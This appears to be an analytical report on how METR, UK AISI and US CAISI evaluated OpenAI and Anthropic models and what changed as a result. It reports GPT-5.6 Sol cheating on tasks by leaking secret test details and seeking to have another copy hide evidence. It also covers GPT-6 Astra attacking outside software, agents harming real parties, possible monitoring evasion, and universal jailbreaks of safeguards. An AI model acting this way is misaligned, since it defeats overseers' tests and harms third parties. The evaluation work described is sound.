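By June 2026 METR had the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought. METR (2026) still could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

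The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

- When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably.
- When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

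METR considered none of these figures robust. With more time, it might have closed the loopholes and repeated the tasks, but its task suite would still have been unreliable for a model with a time horizon of hundreds of hours.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had classified Sol as below even the lower "High" level in that category, which METR's published conclusion did not confirm.

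METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence, and OpenAI had told METR about them. But METR said it might worry more if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid the monitoring. METR thought a traditional pre-deployment test could not determine whether this had happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

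### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's response to METR's advice is easiest to measure in a review that involved no access window. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's staff ran experiments in which they retrained the model to be dangerous, and METR was among the outside assessors of those experiments. Without running the model, METR read an early draft of the method, descriptions of the training data and transcripts from a trial on the older o4-mini, and then questioned OpenAI's researchers.

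METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as incorporated, which means it declined eight. METR's own count was slightly lower:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to bring out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
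| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other 11. The two organisations' counts may have differed by one because METR classed the sixth urgent recommendation as partly addressed.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts in three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the data it used for the dangerous retraining. Other changes were more limited. METR had asked for graphs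 showing how results in biology and cybersecurity improved when the model could use more computing power, and it counted this as implemented although OpenAI published them for only one test.

METR's published review omits some of OpenAI's reasons for declining recommendations, but explains the dispute over the urgent item that remained partly unresolved. METR had asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a "holistic process" that draws on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning for them. Without the thresholds, an outsider cannot tell how close a model came to High or whether OpenAI applied its own rule.

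OpenAI also limited what METR could recommend. Recommendations had to concern better tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed recommendations about safeguards, which may explain why METR made one and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

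METR's advice probably had more effect because OpenAI had not yet run the final experiments on gpt-oss, and so could still change them, and because the recommendations went to the Safety Advisory Group as well as to the researchers. The advice could therefore improve the evidence behind OpenAI's decision. The correction to ProtocolQA may have lasted beyond the review, because OpenAI used the test again for GPT-5 the same month.

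METR made one material cut at OpenAI's request before publishing. The cut text compared the final paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded on the thresholds, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore have one fewer comparison for checking what OpenAI adopted.

### Access, time and influence

The largest change over these three years was the growth in METR's access. METR could not see o3's internal reasoning and explained in April 2025 why that mattered. It later received reasoning traces for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided them across several releases, so this counts as a lasting change in how the company has its models tested. METR may not be solely responsible, since Apollo, in its work on o3, had also suggested looking at the reasoning.

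Among the tests with a published length, METR's time rose from one week for GPT-4.5 to 15 days for o3 and three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All were shorter than 20 business days. The shorter test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is defensible because it was a modest improvement on a model METR already knew.

There is no public evidence that METR gained influence over whether or when OpenAI released a model. Sol's launch was unusual because of a request from the US government, not because of METR's test. The government had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI later said that it had put the model through its "most extensive evaluation period yet", a mix of human and automated testing, before opening it to everyone.

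METR's legal position in 2026 still resembled the one it had described for GPT-4. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk in the Sol report that depended on non-public information. METR said that it had changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, and that it had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Five months later, it reached a new pilot agreement with OpenAI.

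## Government institutes as standing outside testers

METR has repeatedly evaluated OpenAI's models, funded by donations and on largely informal terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are permanent, publicly funded evaluators. If outsiders gain influence by working with a developer's systems over a long period, we should see it in these two institutes' records.

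Both institutes were originally called the AI Safety Institute. The British one (AISI) was founded in 2023 and by February 2024 had begun testing models before their release. AISI's publication list shows work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, on three more Claude models in 2025, and on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026. It also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A standing evaluator can still have very little time with a model, as when AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

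### What the agreements require

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The American institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements to their models, working closely with the British institute.

Both companies call the work voluntary, and neither describes a duty to submit every model, wait for the results or act on them. An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer and, in time, the public, but under these arrangements it cannot delay a launch.

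The results have also tended to reach the public after the model does. The two institutes tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and AISI's list dates the published findings to 18 December. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but outsiders could not have used them to question the launch beforehand.

### Fixes that the developers credited to the institutes

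On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of what the institutes had done for them: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both refer to "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The main findings and responses were these:

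| Developer and tester | Finding | Response | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CAISI | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Repaired within one business day | One-off fix |
| OpenAI, AISI | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse | Repairs to the product, to the enforcement of rules and to the filters | Mostly one-off fixes |
| OpenAI, AISI | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system | OpenAI improved the system and measured it against the collected attacks | Possible change of procedure |
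| Anthropic, both institutes | Weaknesses in early filters | Patched | One-off fix |
| Anthropic, both institutes | A universal jailbreak that the usual detection missed | Anthropic restructured the safeguards | Change of design |

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer and browses the web for its user. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws very quickly, but the product was already on the market. In its account, OpenAI mentions no change to how it prepares such products for release.

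AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to either launch. AISI attacked a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The testers had access to helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI could also switch off individual layers of protection so that AISI could test the others separately.

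By the end AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, according to OpenAI. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account first. (OpenAI had exempted AISI's testers from such bans.)

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that looks for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and found weaknesses before and after release. Most of the findings led to patches or better detection. In one case, Anthropic decided patching a single exploit was not enough, and says it fundamentally restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

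This is the strongest claim in either account. A patch blocks one route of attack, whereas a redesign may also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet and can protect later models that use the same filters. A redesign does not by itself change which tests a model has to pass or who approves its release. Anthropic gives no date for the redesign and no measure of how well it worked, so outsiders cannot trace its effect on later releases.

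OpenAI's collection of attacks is closer to a lasting change in procedure. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described regression testing, in which the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer work. OpenAI's summary of the practice does not specify whose attacks it uses, but if they include AISI's from 2025, AISI's findings still affect what a new model must withstand after engineers fixed the original faults.

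Both accounts come from companies that had good reason to show that voluntary cooperation works. Neither account lists advice that the company rejected, although OpenAI's record of the gpt-oss review did. The institutes' statements add little independent support. NIST wrote that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements at the companies, but it referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI referred its readers to the same posts.

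AISI's measurements over a longer period are better evidence that safeguards improved, though they cannot show why. The time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Every system tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied widely. The institutes cannot be credited with all of the improvement, because developers were also paying for much other testing. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards alone.

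### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 AISI was reporting cybersecurity abilities that might have justified holding a model back. Its main test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the network exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

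AISI published these results after Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and limited who could use it. Anthropic attributed that limit to the model's increased capabilities, and AISI's report mentions no change in response to its tests. AISI may have given Anthropic its results privately before the announcement, but the public record gives no reason to think the decision to limit access depended on them, since a developer can see such a large jump in capabilities in its own tests.

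The institute later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. The checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second, previously unsolved simulated network in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of a single model can significantly change estimates of what AI systems can do. An evaluator whose access ended at launch would have missed this improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

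AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour as well as its skill before the model's release on 3 September 2026. The testers gave Astra a hard security exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident, to see whether it would attack software outside the exercise, for instance by planting malicious code in a project that other people rely on. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) in the main version, where the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

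OpenAI included these results in the system card it published at launch. AISI published its own report 25 days later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the report put the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate differs from the 12% in the system card probably because the test conditions or counting methods differed, so the gap should not be read as a rise. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off in these tests. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

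These findings raised a serious question about the model, but OpenAI did not connect them with any change to the launch date, access or safeguards. OpenAI based its judgement that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity on its own investigation. It attributed the monitoring it introduced at launch to its experience of using Astra internally. When AISI later suggested that monitoring and isolation might be needed on top of OpenAI's standard safeguards, the monitoring was already running. The evaluation therefore changed a document and may have supported precautions OpenAI was already taking.

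The system card mentions a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing "and remediation". Outsiders who attacked Astra's safeguards probably led to some repairs, much as they had in 2025.

In December AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which has modern protections and no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

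GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks before these findings came out. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public one had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access, the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's response does not show that AISI's result led to those safeguards, because AISI had deliberately tested the model with its protections disabled.

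The December test most clearly affected other people's defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, but warned them not to read the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected network. Informing the government is half of AISI's stated purpose, so a test can be worth its cost to the public even if the developer changes nothing.

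### The model that AISI did not receive

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. This was reportedly the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Comparable American organisations did receive access. Neither Anthropic nor the British government announced an end to their cooperation, and in October AISI published further research on the older Mythos 5.

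Anthropic did not explain its decision. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to keep the model from AISI, but nobody has confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the Financial Times's reporting. In June, the American government had temporarily banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Mythos 5.1 was available only to approved American organisations, but this does not fully explain the omission, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, according to eWeek.

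Security may also have played a part. On 28 July AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken harmful action against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of the recorded actions involved Mythos 5, and Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations. A developer might reasonably hesitate to send AISI a more capable model a month later.

Whatever the reason, years of cooperation did not guarantee AISI access to the next model. Its funding continued, but AISI still needed the developer's consent to access each release, as METR and Apollo do.

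### Does continuity explain the deeper changes?

OpenAI wrote that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value" than single tests before a launch. Anthropic wrote that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to find more complex weaknesses. The developers' examples support this. CAISI found a use for flaws it had first dismissed, and AISI could check whether OpenAI's repairs worked by attacking the system again. Apollo had no chance to retest Claude Opus 4 after repairs before its release. AISI could also check that refusals to help with safety research had fallen from one Claude model to the next.

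Continuity cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI was also a standing evaluator throughout 2026, and its tests of Mythos Preview and Astra had no comparable visible effect. Those tests measured a model's capabilities or behavior, while the work that changed safeguards in 2025 attacked the safeguards themselves. A successful attack exposes a defect that engineers can reproduce, fix and retest. Engineers can't learn what to fix from a finding that a model completes 22 of 32 steps, and that finding affects the release only if someone has decided in advance what score is too high. METR returned to OpenAI for nine models and mostly tested capabilities, which may be one reason it is credited with so few changes.

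Government authority mattered more for who could use a model than for how its safeguards were designed. AISI has no legal power over an American company, yet Anthropic credits it and CAISI jointly with the findings behind its safeguards, so a redesign apparently did not require formal authority. The American export ban of June 2026 followed the authorities' discovery of a jailbreak, according to Minval Politika, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. No known finding by a non-profit evaluator has had an effect on that scale. It is unclear whether CAISI found the jailbreak, and the effect came from the government's control over exports rather than from a testing agreement. OpenAI also limited the first launch of GPT-5.6 Sol after a request from Washington.

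Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack, especially about nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, and reported that it was already using the filter on Claude's traffic. Here government expertise led to a new safeguard without a series of release tests. Such expertise may also have helped find jailbreaks. The AISI team that looked for jailbreaks at OpenAI combined skill in attacking AI systems with knowledge of biosecurity, and Anthropic credits governments with deep expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity and threat modelling. But neither company's account from 2025 mentions classified information, and private firms have some of the same skills, including SpecterOps, which built Zero Energy with AISI.

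The companies' wish for good relations with governments is harder to rule out. Schwartz's TechRadar commentary, *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, suggested that a government's approval would help OpenAI win trust, and that its lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose. OpenAI wants a single national regime in place of separate state laws, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. It therefore gains from publishing examples of CAISI's usefulness. This could explain why the public knows so much about fixes that followed the institutes' work and so little about those that followed other evaluators' work. It does not explain why the companies made the fixes, since OpenAI would presumably have repaired a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers whoever had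 reported it.

Continuity is therefore a plausible cause of the deeper changes to safeguards, but the companies also gave the institutes unusually deep access, including early prototypes, internal documents and, at Anthropic, the filters' scores for each attempt. A contractor with the same material for three weeks might find many of the same weaknesses. But unless the developer renewed the contract, the contractor could not have attacked OpenAI's safeguards again after each round of repairs, as AISI did between May and August 2025.

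## METR's reviews of Anthropic, from risk reports to an office inside the company

Since 2025, Anthropic has shown METR more and more of its internal evidence. METR first commented on a report about a single model, later studied data from across the company, and in October 2026 placed six employees in Anthropic's offices. Among the documented cases, this is the best candidate for a lasting change in how a developer makes decisions, because METR returned several times and did most of the work without a launch deadline.

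### Three reviews of risk reports

In a risk report, Anthropic sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it may keep using them. METR reviews the argument and nonpublic evidence, then publishes its opinion on whether the evidence is good enough. A reviewer can do this without testing a new model, and can do it long after a launch.

The first review covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR also used its own earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete. It published the review on 28 October 2025, according to *Featured Research*, METR's dated list of its work with companies. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months by then, so the review could not affect its release, but it gave the two organisations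 a method they could reuse.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR received an unredacted sabotage risk report dated 11 February, then a revised version on 3 March. It published reviews of both on 12 March, so the work took about a month at most. METR advised readers to rely on its review of the February version, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version.

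Because METR published both reviews, readers can see that Anthropic rewrote the report while METR was reviewing it, and that the first version made a weaker argument. METR added an appendix to each document on how its two reviews differed.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by Opus 4.6's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought several of the claims behind this conclusion needed more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's tests could detect bad intentions in a model that recognises when it is being tested. This problem had led Apollo to give up its own assessment of Opus 4.6. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic study evaluation awareness more deeply and investigate whether the model could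 disguise harmful reasoning.

METR was more confident because customers had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible evidence to use in March, but it did not exist in February, when Anthropic was deciding whether to launch. We therefore cannot infer from METR's agreement what it would have advised before the release.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the risk that models up to Opus 4.6 could automate AI research and development. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. As before, METR produced an original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

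Much of the evidence behind that report was not public, including Anthropic's own tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the report. For an earlier review, METR read five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

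### Four companies at once

While reviewing the sabotage report, METR was also studying the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

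METR's warning about small, unnoticed rogue deployments came from this study. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* added that the agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust, meaning able to withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The study covered companies, not single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, regardless of product launches. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

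The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use. All four companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

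A company could also leave without anyone finding out, a weakness METR itself pointed out. If Google had withdrawn in April before approving any disclosures, for example, readers in May would not have learned that it had taken part. METR also admitted that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, had avoided conspicuous comparisons between companies, and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It said it made such choices partly because it needed good working relationships. One reader commented under the summary that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

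METR stood by its conclusions, which are easier to believe because it was open about these compromises. But in its summary, METR mentions no change that Anthropic or any of the others made as a result. It does describe a smaller exercise that anticipated the office arrangement. At an Anthropic employee's suggestion, one person from METR spent three weeks testing some of the company's systems for monitoring its own agents.

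### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than safety staff expect. Outsiders have little evidence about this because most of the research happens inside a few companies.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what Anthropic provided. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing efficiency, records that credited progress to particular employees, and spending on AI agents over time. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance. Two of the Anthropic researchers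 who knew most about the subject met METR frequently and did analysis for it. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

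METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR was uncertain about this figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported working up to 12 times faster with the newest internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

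Two details show what METR gained from its access and time. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also changed its mind several times about whether a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would soon slow Anthropic down. It eventually found no convincing evidence of such a bottleneck within the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion. An evaluator who had to report after three weeks might well have published a different one.

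During the same period, METR did an ordinary pre-release test for Anthropic of Claude Opus 5.5, which went on sale on 22 September. METR had ten business days of access to the model through Anthropic's API and tested its capabilities on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to determine whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

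### What Anthropic removed

After the eleven-week assessment, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could also state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR thought this left the public relying too much on METR's judgement.

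Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

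The second reason is serious, because a recipe for faster AI research is valuable to competitors even if an evaluator publishes it for the sake of safety. But Anthropic would also have a commercial motive for cutting the same passages, so readers cannot tell from a redaction which reason mattered more. The blogger thezvi would have preferred fewer cuts, but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggested that Congress should demand the complete version. Letting a legislature or regulator read the full text in private would solve part of the problem, since it could check METR's reasoning without informing Anthropic's rivals.

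METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR had also read a private version of the August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

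In May, METR had criticised the same section of the previous report. The faults were different, and Anthropic may have had less data in August than METR had by the end of October. Still, the earlier review did not ensure that the next report gave the public an accurate picture.

### The move into Anthropic's offices

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer arrangement on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei saw this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon pledged to match the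 commitment.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that the arrangement had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, and says they should not hold shares in the company.

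Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, that the METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of the models).

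METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up:

| Tier | Access | Who controls publication | Evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve the text | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

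SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Once the current review is finished, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. The consultancy Accenture is to contribute through its AI business, Faculty, which would evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said its arrangements with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, and its talks with Hugging Face had only begun.

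Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including the three kinds of information that are off limits. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly and describe in general terms what is missing, without revealing the content.

This differs from the eleven-week assessment, in which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. The new right to object may discourage unnecessary cuts, because a company would have to defend cuts that its own evaluator had called unjustified, but it does not restore the missing evidence. The figures that Anthropic withheld in November concerned how it makes progress in training. If the permitted categories cover such figures, the embedded team could face the same problem.

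The terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over this because they feared that reviewers would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, said that agreement was difficult because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to explain a risk. METR had published its own proposals for such agreements the day before Anthropic's announcement.

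The embedded team had apparently published nothing by late November 2026. The two reports of 5 November were not its results, although they appeared three weeks after METR moved in. McCandlish said that the acceleration study had begun well before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that the study was also separate from METR's investigation of the year's hacking incidents. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but it tested models already available to the public.

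### A weaker promise to stop

Anthropic changed its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between the two versions of the Opus 4.6 risk report that METR reviewed. The policy's third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic built it around risk reports, which gave outside reviewers more to examine, but dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

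An adverse finding now has less force, even though METR's access to evidence grew in the months after Anthropic rewrote its policy. The old pledge would have given Anthropic a reason to pause if an evaluator convinced it that its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic can accept the same finding and continue because a rival is close behind.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt Anthropic. He objected that the company had given up its commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. He also complained that a second framework, written to supplement the policy, contained nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports Amodei's reply that both changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that a company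 at the frontier has much more power to raise standards across the industry, so Anthropic could lose that influence if it paused and let competitors overtake it.

Whether this is convincing depends on how other companies respond to Anthropic's example. Its position at the front may do some good if they copy its safeguards and embedded evaluators, but if they mostly copy its speed, the flexibility Amodei defends makes the race faster. According to METR's figures, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace by the time Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

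### Documents and decisions

Anthropic has put several risk reports in a row through outside review and continued the practice after each engagement ended. By the standard used for the other cases, that is a lasting change in procedure. METR helped create it by conducting the first review, a pilot, although Anthropic had invited METR and may have planned the later reviews from the start. The reviews check Anthropic's reasoning about risk, but the company has not made a release depend on the result.

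Timing is one reason, because METR considered a threshold only when it was too late to affect the models concerned. Its review of the Opus 4 report came out five months after that model's launch, and its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report came out five weeks after launch. For the August report, nearly four months had passed since the date of the models under review. The Opus 5.5 evaluation came out on launch day, but it was a preliminary test in which METR made no judgement about Anthropic's thresholds.

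The reviews' known effects before November were on documents. Anthropic revised the argument in its sabotage report, and METR expected similar revisions to the section on automated research. Such revisions have some value, because a company that has to write a more rigorous argument may discover that it does not believe the conclusion. Staff who know that METR will read the private evidence may also collect better evidence, though outsiders would not see this effect. But no source credits any of these reviews with delaying or restricting a Claude model.

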